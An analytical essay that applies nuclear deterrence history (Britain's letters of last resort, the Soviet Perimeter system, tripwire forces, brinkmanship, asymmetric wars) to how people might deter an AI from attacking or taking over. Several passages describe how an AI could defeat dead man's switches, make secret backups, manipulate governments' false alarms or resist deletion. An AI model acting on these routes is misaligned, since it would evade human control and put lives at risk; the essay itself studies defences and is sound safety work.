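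The commander first has to establish that the government is gone. Under the 1983 procedure, a commander could begin opening the instructions after either clear evidence of a nuclear attack on Britain or four hours of silence from all British naval communications. Later commanders reportedly also check whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

The letters provide an order when no leader is alive to give one, but retaliation still depends on the prime minister who writes the letter and the commander who opens it. By the time the commander reads it, deterrence has failed and revenge will save nobody. A prime minister who foresees this might write "do not retaliate", and a commander might disobey an order to fire. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the letter orders retaliation and a 60% chance that the commander would obey, the attacker should expect retaliation with a probability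 of 30%. Because the letters are secret, a prime minister can decide against revenge without weakening the threat.

### What Perimeter does

The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that Perimeter is really one of several ways to send a launch order, and that "Dead Hand" describes the wider Soviet approach to command. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, sets out the sequence roughly as follows:

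1. When the early-warning system detects an attack, the leaders can issue a "preliminary command". This connects the channels that carry a launch order, but does not launch anything.
2. Command posts wait for the leaders' decision.
3. If a reserve command post loses contact with the leadership and has confirmation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it can issue the launch order itself.
4. Perimeter's command rockets can then fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the missiles. Surviving missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews.

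*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by Podvig, adds that the rockets would transmit for 20 to 50 minutes. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan.

Perimeter cannot replace weapons that an attacker has already destroyed. The Russian general Viktor Yesin, quoted on the blog Russian Defense Policy, warned that by the time the system was working, Russia could launch only the weapons that had survived the first strike.

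### Whether anyone had to turn a key

Accounts conflict on whether a human still had to give the final order. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set them off, Korobushin replied that the system was switched on only in a crisis.

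Other evidence suggests that people remained part of the launch process. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, designers originally planned for the rockets to launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order in time. The Soviet authorities rejected this because they might not have been able to stop the process. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig also published a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. He is unlikely to have complained if the system was already fully automatic.

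In 2006 Podvig maintained that Perimeter had no automatic response. He now accepts that an automatic mode was possible in the 1980s, but still thinks the Soviet Union never used it. He also cites a retired Russian general, Victor Khalin, who wrote that a reserve command post inside a mountain in the Urals has been able to work in automatic or non-automatic mode since its upgrade.

That upgrade was large. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) shows from procurement records that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable for the site. Podvig accepts that the upgrade was significant but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia had never turned the system off. Public sources don't establish which mode Russia would use in a war.

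The difference between the modes may be small. Podvig asks whether it matters if an officer turns a key when a red light comes on or the signal goes directly to the key's circuit. For an article in *Wired*, Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

There is some evidence that officers do not automatically obey a signal. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty command centers an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the mistake. But they received that order in peacetime. Officers would have much less reason to doubt an order if their instruments showed nuclear explosions and they had lost contact with Moscow.

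### Why automation makes a threat easier to believe

An attacker may hope that a surviving officer will see no point in killing millions of people for revenge. If retaliation is automatic, it depends on whether the equipment works, not on anyone's willingness to use it.

But such a machine can deter only an attacker who knows about it. Belyakov's document proposed notifying the adversary when the automatic system came on. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, and its 1984 test attracted little attention even though Western satellites monitored it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The head of the CIA had apparently not heard of Perimeter, so it can have done little to deter the United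 States.

In The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson explains that Soviet officials feared the United States would disable the system if it knew about it, and that they built it partly to deter themselves. Leaders who fear being killed before they can retaliate have a reason to launch at the first warning. If they trust that retaliation will follow anyway, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. This works even if the enemy does not know the system exists. A reliable automatic shutdown could similarly give people less reason to attack an AI on ambiguous evidence.

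### The price of a false trigger

Suppose an automatic device has a 0.1% chance of going off by mistake each year. Over 50 years, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a false trigger would be as bad as the attack, the device is worth having only if it lowers the chance of attack over those 50 years by more than about five percentage points. It might be worth having if the chance of attack would otherwise be 10%, but at 3% it would do more harm than good even if it prevented every attack.

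More generally, let *f* be the chance of a false trigger and *k* how bad a false trigger would be compared with an attack. The device is worth having only if it lowers the chance of attack by more than *f* × *k*. This calculation makes the device look better than it is, because it leaves out the people who would die in the retaliation if the device failed to deter an attack.

A human operator, or a switch that stays off in normal times, can reduce the risk. In the table, the operator is assumed to catch nine out of ten false triggers but also to refuse to retaliate after half of all real attacks.

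| Arrangement | Chance of retaliation after a real attack | Chance of a false launch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, always on | 100% | 4.9% |
| Operator must confirm | 50% | 0.5% |
| Automatic, on for one week a year | 100% in that week | 0.1% |

The attacker in the basic example held back if the chance of retaliation was above 9%, so an unreliable operator would deter it as well as a machine would, with about a tenth of the accident risk. The case for full automation is strong only if operators would almost certainly refuse, or if the threatened harm is small enough that the attacker would accept a substantial chance of it. The last row is probably too optimistic, because a false trigger is most likely in the week when leaders switch the device on.

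Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody could test whether they had succeeded. RAND analysts later treated the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently.

Some errors are hard for a trigger's designers to foresee. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The program showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers called it off seven minutes before the supposed impact. Perimeter's requirement for real explosions protects against this kind of mistake, but not every kind. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single nuclear explosion if they thought it was an accident,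 an exception a machine could make only if somebody had thought to program it.

### Dead man's switches against an AI

A dead man's switch acts when a person stops doing something, such as holding down a lever. People on internet forums have proposed using such switches against AI. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes one that would shut an AI down by default if something compromised the system, without anyone having to notice the threat and react. Killing the operators or cutting their communications would then be useless to an AI, because either would trigger the switch.

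*Exploring last-resort measures for AI alignment* describes a switch that would unplug the AI if humanity died out. The switch would act too late to save anyone, but according to the post, an AI that knew about it would have a reason to keep people alive. *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation* adds that a superintelligent AI with plenty of resources could keep everyone alive and happy using a small fraction of them. If so, even a modest risk of retaliation might be enough to deter it from killing people.

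The most extreme proposal would station astronauts on an asteroid. If they saw the lights on Earth go out, they would send self-replicating machines to destroy whatever the AI was trying to achieve. One reply was that an AI able to threaten everyone on Earth could probably defeat this system as well, and another was that it could avoid triggering the retaliation by leaving the lights on.

Perimeter was harder to fool in this way because a nuclear attack unavoidably produces light, pressure and radioactivity. An AI could choose a takeover that did not affect what the switch measured. If the switch depended on certain people staying alive, the AI could keep them in comas and kill everyone else, as one supporter of such switches admitted. A broader trigger, such as several governments falling silent at once, would detect more kinds of takeover, but a solar storm might set it off.

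The person who proposed the asteroid wondered whether ten separate mechanisms would be too many for an AI to defeat. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is then 10% with one mechanism and 65% with ten. But if each has a 0.1% yearly chance of going off by mistake, the chance of at least one accident over 50 years rises from 4.9% to 39%. If each mechanism could destroy the Earth, the added reliability would not come close to justifying that risk.

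A switch that cut off computing power would be far less dangerous to people. If a mistaken shutdown were 1% as bad as an AI attack, and mistaken shutdowns happened once every 100 years on average, the switch would have to lower the 50-year chance of attack by only half a percentage point to be worth having. That threshold will rise as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI, because a mistaken shutdown will then hurt people more. *Exploring last-resort measures for AI alignment* also warns that one country could use false triggers as a weapon against another's datacenters.

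A commenter on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* objected that if people could guarantee the conditions such a switch needs, they would probably have already solved AI control and would not need the switch. The reply was that a single switch might cut off 60% of a model's processors and immediately make it less capable. The objection is too strong in one respect, because deterrence does not require a guarantee. But the reply holds only if much of the computing is in one place, and an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere would lose much less.

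### Infrastructure that people have to keep renewing

Humans could also make sure that an AI's infrastructure stops working without human maintenance. Nobody would then have to order retaliation or build a device that detects an attack. AI already depends on human labor in this way, though nobody planned it.

People could also deliberately make an AI more dependent on them. One proposal is to build chips that pause after a set number of calculations until someone enters a secret key. But an AI can get around this more easily than it can replace human skills. It can steal the key or force someone to reveal it, whereas to do without electricians it needs machines that can do their work.

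With monthly renewals, an AI could have up to a month to find a way around the mechanism after people stopped cooperating. Daily renewals would shorten that to a day but cause more accidental stoppages. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing by accident, monthly renewals would cause an unplanned stoppage in about 1% of years, and daily renewals in about 31%. These stoppages would be a nuisance, but much easier to recover from than a false nuclear launch.

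Like any dependence on human labor, this protects people less well against conquest than against extermination. If an AI forced the maintenance workers to continue, they could retaliate only by deliberately stopping work under threat. Retaliation would then depend again on their willingness to carry it out.

The protection also depends on whether an AI's infrastructure can run without people for longer than the AI needs to replace them. If its datacenters would fail after two years and it needs five years to build robots that can repair them, killing everyone would destroy the AI too. If it had enough spare parts for six years, it could keep running until the robots were ready.

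Robotics shortens the time an AI needs to become self-sufficient. One forum commenter guessed that it could start with little more than a datacenter, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. An AI that runs supply chains could also lengthen the time it can last without human suppliers, because it could order extra parts and spread them across many warehouses without arousing much suspicion. A company that kept people doing some tasks for safety would have higher costs than competitors that automated them.

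## Making a self-destructive threat believable

Maintenance workers who went on strike against an AI that had conquered them might die for it, and the strike would not undo the conquest. If the AI expected them to realize this, the threat of a strike would do little to deter it. Any threat that would also ruin the party carrying it out has the same problem. Making the threat is sensible while it might still prevent an attack, but after the attack, carrying it out only adds to the damage.

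If two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear exchange on purpose, so it is unclear why either should ever give way. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this the fundamental credibility problem of nuclear deterrence.

One solution is to automate the decision, as Perimeter's designers considered doing. Schelling proposed two others. A state can station a few soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them, hoping their deaths would draw their country into the war. Or it can keep raising the risk of an accidental disaster until the other side backs down.

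### Tripwire forces

A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack or slow it much. It is stationed where the attacker must hit it, so that the attack kills citizens of a larger power. Schelling's example was West Berlin, surrounded by communist East Germany, where 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, faced the Soviet army. Schelling wrote of what these troops could do, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought American pride and reputation would then force the United States to respond.

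Such troops commit a nuclear power to defending an ally more firmly than a treaty does. Politicians can often find a way out of a treaty, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. The troops aren't needed to detect an invasion, as the strategist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1961.

In the basic condition, the soldiers are supposed to raise *q*, the chance of retaliation. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that they raise it much. In October 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993.

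An attacker may also hope to win before help arrives, which strategists call a *fait accompli*. The larger power then has to accept the loss or fight a harder war to reverse it, so even an attacker that expects a response may go ahead.

Reiter and Poast's main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had assured him that it would be over within days.

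The United States intervened within days of the invasion that June. This was the response that a tripwire is supposed to threaten, but the prospect of it had not deterred Stalin, who was counting on a quick victory.

Korea is an imperfect test because much else changed between Stalin's refusal and his approval. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the communists won the civil war in China. Another explanation is that a speech in January 1950 encouraged Stalin. In it, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. They do not claim that the troop withdrawal was enough by itself to cause the invasion.

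They also discuss Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. They argue that a small British force would not have deterred Germany, because German generals already expected Britain to fight and thought its army would arrive too late. A larger force might have, since the German plan depended on taking the fortress city of Liège quickly. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that Liège needed 60,000 defenders. Liège had 25,000 and fell only two days behind the German schedule. But nobody can check what Germany would have done if a British army had been there.

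Archives opened since the Cold War indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, the greatest apparent success of a tripwire force. Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison had no planned attack to deter. But the garrison may be the reason there was no plan, if it made an invasion look hopeless from the start.

### What the surveys found

In two experiments for *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, Musgrave and Ward (2021) presented Americans with hypothetical attacks on troops stationed abroad to test whether such attacks make the public want to fight. The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to be motivated more by revenge than by concern for reputation.

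In an article about American forces in South Korea, the political science website Good Authority described a survey that varied the number of American troops in a country under attack. Support for intervention was about 3 percentage points higher with tens of thousands of troops there than with none. A few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty and approval by the UN Security Council each added about 5 points.

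The smaller force did as well as the larger one, which counts in Schelling's favor, since a tripwire is not supposed to depend on size. But both forces had only a small effect. Deaths may matter more once a leader has made a public threat. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which people disapproved more of a president who failed to carry out a threat to intervene if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain with the deaths of four pilots.

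Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) are more favorable to stationing troops abroad. In *Being There*, they found in data since the Second World War that deterrence worked better for American allies when more of the United States' military capability was on their soil, and failed more often when more of it was nearby but outside their territory. They interpret this as evidence that troops in an ally's territory signal commitment. But such troops also help to win the first battle, so the result is compatible with Reiter and Poast's view that strength is what deters.

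The two sides disagree more directly about small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes even a small force enough to commit the larger power to fight. The surveys found only modest effects, so they give that argument limited support.

### Who would come to humanity's aid

A tripwire protects a weak party by committing a stronger one to its defense. The United States backed West Berlin, but humanity as a whole has no stronger protector, except perhaps other AI systems.

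People could still use tripwires to link countries together, making it harder for an AI to make a separate peace with each. If staff from ten countries worked at every datacenter's power cutoff, an attack on any one site could kill citizens of all ten, which might make a joint response somewhat more likely. But it would not make the response any more harmful to the AI. In Berlin, the threatened response was harmful because the United States could use its army and nuclear weapons.

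To use another AI as a patron, people would need one that could seriously harm the attacker and would lose something if people came to harm. Schelling relied on pride, reputation and public anger to connect a patron to those it protects. An AI may have none of these, but the connection could be physical instead. If the patron drew its electricity from the same power stations as several large cities, an attacker could not destroy those stations without hurting the patron too.

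However, the attacker could offer the friendly AI another source of power in return for staying out. The two might also be copies of the same model with the same goals. Even if neither were true, people would depend on a patron strong enough to deter a superior AI, and they would need some reason to think the patron would not become a threat itself.

A *fait accompli* would also be easier for an AI than it was for Kim, who expected to need days. If an AI could disable people's defenses in minutes, even a loyal patron might find nothing left to save.

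### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's other answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), does not need a patron. A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin might still put bombers on alert or begin a limited war. Each step carries some chance that events will escalate out of control, perhaps because a warning system gives a false alarm or a local commander misreads a map. The threat is easier to believe because the leader only has to accept a somewhat greater risk of disaster, without choosing the disaster itself.

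Schelling compared this to rocking a boat. One passenger may not believe that the other would deliberately capsize it and drown them both, but may still give in once the boat starts to tip.

Strategists call such a contest brinkmanship. Powell stresses that it does not require recklessness, since at each point a party can choose to quit or hold out a little longer, and it may hate both options. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 thought nuclear war could come without anyone deliberately starting it. They accepted some of that risk and used it to influence Soviet choices.

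RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among security scholars, considers Trachtenberg's argument that leaders did not lose control of events at the outbreak of the First World War, the classic example of such a loss. If leaders usually keep control, brinkmanship involves less real risk than Schelling supposed, though it could still work on opponents who believe in the risk.

The idea is still influential. An August 2026 essay in War Room, published by the US Army War College, recommends it as a way to deter China from attacking Taiwan.

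### How much risk each side will accept

Let *W* be the value a party places on winning a dispute, *L* the value it places on conceding, and *D* the value it places on disaster. Suppose the party knows that its opponent will give way once the risk of disaster reaches *r*. Holding out until then is worth (1 − *r*)*W* + *rD* on average, while conceding is worth *L*. The party does better to hold out as long as

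*r* < (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *D*)

Powell calls this maximum acceptable risk the party's resolve.

Suppose an AI demands control of the power grid and people refuse. Both sides value winning at 0 and disaster at -100. People value conceding at -80, because they would then depend on the AI for almost everything, so they will accept up to an 80% risk of disaster to avoid it. The AI values dropping its demand at -10, so it will accept a risk of only up to 10%. The numbers rest on the assumption that people have more at stake.

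Powell shows that a crisis arises only when it is unclear which side is more resolute, so that each may hope the other will back down first. If both sides know that people would outlast the AI, the AI has no reason to run any risk and drops its demand at once.

Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the sides bid by accepting risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides have to run the risk at which the loser quits. Because the loser runs this risk too, the sides usually stop far short of their limits. A side's limit, or resolve, is the greatest risk it would accept for a guaranteed win. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A side whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out a little longer makes a win only somewhat more likely.

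So in the power grid example, people might not have to run a risk anywhere near 80%. Their high limit matters mainly because the AI expects them to hold out longer than it would.

### What backups would change

An AI could raise its own limit by reducing what it would lose in a disaster. In the table, the AI still loses 10 by conceding, but backups are assumed to save part of the 100 it would otherwise lose in a disaster.

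| Share of the loss that backups prevent | AI's loss in a disaster | Risk the AI will accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 50% |
| 87.5% | 12.5 | 80% |
| 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 95% | 5 | Any risk, because disaster is better than conceding |

If backups save half of what the AI would lose in a disaster, it is still far less resolute than people. If they save 87.5%, it is as resolute as people are, and if they save more than 90%, it never yields, because even certain disaster would be less bad for it than conceding.

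Powell found a similar pattern when he studied a missile defense to protect the United States against a small nuclear state. A moderately effective defense made little difference to whether the United States would intervene. With a better one, the United States was willing to push harder, so it was less clear which side would hold out longer. This raised the risk of a nuclear attack and, up to a point, the risk that a weapon would get through. The defense had to be almost flawless before an attack became less likely than with no defense.

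By the same reasoning, people might be in most danger from a confrontation with an AI whose backups were good but not perfect. The AI in the example would concede if it had no backups. If its backups were perfect, it would never concede, and people who knew that would have no reason to start a contest. With good but imperfect backups, each side might think it could outlast the other. An AI could also make backups secretly, so people might enter a crisis believing that it would quit at 10% when its real limit was much higher.

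### Whether the AI would share the risk

Powell gives two conditions for brinkmanship. There must be an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and they must be able to take actions that raise the risk of that outcome happening through accident or loss of control.

Nuclear war between states could meet both conditions while an AI still needed human infrastructure. Such a war could destroy power stations, datacenters and chip factories, and governments might start one unintentionally if they blamed one another for something the AI had done. Hostile programs are another possibility. Vermeer warned that they might escape human control, which is a serious defect in a weapon but necessary for a threat that leaves something to chance. People might also rush to build a rival AI that neither they nor the first AI could control.

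The risk must also fall if the AI backs down, because otherwise the AI gains nothing by doing so. Governments can take nuclear forces off alert, but they may be unable to recall a program that is copying itself, and they could hardly promise to shut down a rival AI that they did not control. Nuclear alerts therefore fit the theory best, though they also put the people who order them in enormous danger.

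Against a much stronger opponent, there may not be time for much to go wrong. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident. Longer wars leave more time for accidents, and evenly matched wars tend to last longer. With *p* as the attacker's chance of winning the conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

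*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *n* is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and *α* scales how quickly the war ends by conventional means (unrelated to Mohseni's *α*). If the two are equal, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 20% when the sides are evenly matched, about 4.5% when the attacker has a 95% chance of winning, and about 1% when the attacker has a 99% chance. An AI that would accept a risk of up to 10% would avoid the first war but not the other two.

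Schram uses this reasoning to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully. Ending the conflict quickly left less time for it to escalate. Schram also finds that a greater nuclear risk can weaken deterrence, because it makes war worse for the defender too. A defender may then need stronger conventional forces before it is willing to fight.

An AI might also be able to apply pressure without creating much risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a dilemma for states that confront nuclear-armed opponents, because actions that increase the pressure also increase the risk of escalation. It argues that conventional threats work better when a state has an option that can succeed within its own limits on escalation. In a later model by Powell, a challenger similarly uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. An AI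 that could predict its opponents' reactions might find such limited options more easily than a government could.

The AI might also expose people to far more risk than it faced itself. Suppose it moved in advance to datacenters that a war would probably spare, cutting its chance of disaster to a tenth of people's. When people reached their limit of 80%, the AI would face an 8% risk, still below its limit of 10%. People would have to back down first, even though the AI had no backups and minded disaster as much as before.

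An AI that could predict an accident might still be unable to prevent it. It might know, for example, that a frightened general was likely to misread a radar screen, but have no way to stop the mistake. Ten governments that distrust one another would be especially hard to control, and their disunity would help deter the AI because nobody could guarantee that a crisis would stay small. They would lose much of this advantage if the AI ran their communications, because it could then block a false alarm when its own risk was too high, or let one through when it thought people were about to give in.

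## Comparing what each side has at stake

In the power grid example, people could hold out longer than the AI only because they had more to lose by giving in. A well-known explanation of small wars similarly holds that weak parties sometimes beat strong ones because they care more about the outcome. People fighting a superior AI for their survival might have the same advantage, but the evidence for it comes from wars, and most of the weak parties in those wars had already failed to deter an attack.

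### Why big nations lose small wars

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, traced the French and American defeats in Indochina to what each side had at stake. France had ruled Indochina for more than 60 years with a local army of only 15,000, but between 1946 and 1954 it fought there with nearly 200,000 troops and lost. The United States then sent half a million troops to Vietnam and later withdrew.

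The Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States. The war was total for the Vietnamese but limited for their opponents, and a limited war has to compete with a government's other spending priorities. At their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up only about a quarter of one percent of the American population. Sending more was physically possible but politically very hard. As a limited war drags on, taxes rise, conscripts see little reason to die, and people at home question its morality. Mack contrasts the outcry over the bombing of Vietnam with the lack of outcry in Britain over the firebombing of Dresden, which took place in a war where Britain's survival had been at stake.

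The weak side can therefore win without defeating the strong side's army. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." By the American body count, the Tet offensive of 1968 was a military defeat for the Vietnamese revolutionaries, but afterward Washington refused its generals' request for another 200,000 men. In Algeria, French troops destroyed the rebels' network in the capital in 1957, but France gave up the country within five years.

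Mack's argument applies only if the weak side is hard to destroy and keeps inflicting losses. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, it crushed resistance before opposition at home could build up. Soviet leaders also thought their own security was at stake, so they had more reason to persist.

### How often the weak side has won

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) doubted that a state's strength is a good guide to how much it cares about a war. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it thought its empire depended on the sea route around southern Africa. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere.

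Arreguín-Toft listed 197 lopsided wars since 1800. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and included a war if one side's product was at least ten times the other's. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because a state with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers would qualify. In his 2005 book, which shares the title *How the Weak Win Wars* with his article, he put the weak side's overall success rate at 28.5% and found that it had risen steadily. The last column below comes from the article and covers only wars in which he could establish both sides' strategies.

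| Period | Wars | Weak side succeeded | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 12% | 6% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 21% | 10% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 35% | 16% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51% | 22% |

"Succeeded" overstates the weak side's record, since he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side. The 51% is 22 wars out of 43. The article counts the Korean War, which ended in an armistice, as a failure for the strong side, and reclassifying it as a draw would remove the weak side's majority. The book's overall figure also covers the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Its percentages add up only if he counted both as wins for the strong side, though the Taliban were back in power in Afghanistan by 2021.

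His measure of strength also leaves out technology. His list includes the Second Opium War of 1856–60 as a failure for the strong side, so China must have counted as strong and the British and French, who won, as weak. A superior AI with few soldiers might also count as weak by this measure, but it would resemble the British and French much more than the Vietnamese.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is about strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy or block the enemy's armed forces. An indirect strategy aims at the enemy's will to fight, which weak sides attack through guerrilla war and strong sides through violence against civilians. The strong side should win quickly when both sides use the same kind of strategy, because nothing offsets its advantage. When they use different kinds, the weak side can avoid the strong side's attacks and prolong the war. He agrees with Mack that impatience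 at home can end a war, but thinks this happens only when victory takes longer than people expected.

The strong side won 76% of the matched wars, while the weak side succeeded in 63% of the mismatched ones. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7 for matched wars. That is a real difference, but only 22 of the 170 wars were mismatched. The weak side had 35 of its 49 successes in matched wars, where the strong side should have the advantage according to the theory. *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (Arreguín-Toft, 2007) gives Indochina, Vietnam and Afghanistan as examples of mismatched wars, but the 2001 list marks all three as matched, though a footnote in the same article has Vietnam as mismatched.

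Mismatches also explain little of the trend. If the success rates for matched and mismatched wars had stayed constant, the growing share of mismatches would have raised the weak side's success rate by about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 39. Mack's account also has trouble explaining the trend. The Zulus and the Sioux lost in the 1870s, though they presumably had as much at stake as the Vietnamese did a century later.

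### Winning a long war without deterring it

A list of wars cannot show how often resolve deters, because it leaves out any weak country so stubborn that nobody dared to attack it. But it does show that even obvious resolve can fail to deter. The Vietnamese had beaten France at Dien Bien Phu only 11 years before American combat troops arrived. They won again, but probably lost more than a million lives. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, had concluded by 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would mean something close to genocide.

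A weak party can win a war that it failed to deter. Suppose the attacker values victory at 20 and loses 5 for each year of fighting. It has reason to keep fighting as long as it thinks its chance of victory in the coming year is above 25%. If the true chance is 10% but the attacker believes it is 90%, it attacks. Each year without victory lowers its estimate, and it withdraws when the estimate falls below 25%. The weak side has then won, but only after years of destruction that it could have avoided by convincing the attacker of its true chance at the start.

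Attackers seem to make this mistake often. The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900, but only about a third since 1945. Arreguín-Toft thinks very strong states are especially likely to expect a quick victory.

A superior AI might forecast the course of a conflict better than a human attacker would. If people's resistance really would be long and damaging to the AI, it would foresee this and leave them alone. But people could no longer hope to be saved by their attacker's misjudgment, because an AI that forecast well and attacked anyway would probably be right to expect to win.

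### Stakes in nuclear crises and in wars the weak begin

Strategists apply the same idea to nuclear crises, where they call it the balance of interests. If both sides can destroy each other, the one with more at stake should be willing to run more risk. This assumes that leaders know roughly how much risk they would accept. *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (Betts, 1987) gives a reason to doubt that, based on crises over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait and the Middle East in which the United States hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. It suggests that American presidents were not consciously bluffing, but were also not prepared to face the consequences if their threats failed. An opponent could hardly have calculated how far a president would go if the president had not decided that himself.

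Crises are also a biased sample. Downes and Glaser point out that states choose whether to enter a crisis and when to leave, partly based on how much they care. States with little at stake tend to drop out early, so those that remain are likely to have a similar mix of commitment and strength. A strong state that cares little may never enter a serious crisis.

Caring a great deal about a dispute also does not explain why weak states sometimes attack strong ones. Paul (1994) examined six such wars in *Asymmetric Conflicts*, along with occasions when the weaker state considered war and decided against it. He looked at the attacker's strategy, short-term gains in its offensive power, its great-power allies and its domestic politics. The most important factor seemed to be a strategy with limited aims, in which the weaker state tries to seize something quickly and present its opponent with a *fait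 accompli*. Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel had limited aims of this kind.

Such a state only has to believe that its opponent will not think this particular prize is worth a long war, even if the opponent cares more about other things. An AI that was still weaker than people could make the same bet. For example, it might take over some computers abroad in the hope that no government would shut down much of the internet to get them back.

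### What an AI would have at stake

People facing extinction would have everything to lose, but the AI's stake would depend on its goals and on what people would do to it if it gave in.

Some AIs might have little to gain from fighting people. An AI that wanted only to keep a few factories running well, and could already do so, would risk those factories by fighting for the rest of the world. It would resemble Mack's distant power, which can do without the war. But the reasoning of Downes and Glaser applies here too. AIs with modest goals would mostly stay out of a confrontation, so an AI that did confront people would probably want a great deal. If its goals were as insatiable as those of the AI in Mohseni's model, it might value control of the world as highly as people value their lives.

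An AI that expected deletion would have its survival at stake as well. Mack described European settlers in Algeria and Rhodesia as being in a similar position. They were far weaker than France or Britain, but he thought that settlers fighting on their own could in many ways be a more formidable enemy than either country. Almost nothing restrained them from using force because they stood to lose their whole position, while the French government could leave Algeria and still have France.

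Resolve depends on how a party itself weighs winning, conceding and disaster against each other, so comparing resolve doesn't require knowing whether an AI "cares" as intensely as a person does. People could lower an AI's resolve by making concession less bad for it. If conceding means deletion, and deletion is as bad for the AI as the disaster it risks by holding out, then by the earlier formula it will accept any risk to avoid conceding. If people offered to store it instead, and it believed them and minded storage only a fifth as much as deletion, the highest risk of disaster it would accept would fall to 20%.

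The stakes can also rise once a fight begins. Arreguín-Toft notes that the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and the United States in Vietnam may have become far more determined after they intervened. An AI might start with a dispute over one datacenter, then realize that people would never trust it again and would delete it if it lost.

### What would take the place of tired voters

In Mack's account, the costs of a war matter because they turn people at home against it. He thought this could happen without elections. Portugal was a dictatorship, but its elite argued over whether its African wars were worth the money, and in 1974 a coup brought in a government willing to let the colonies go.

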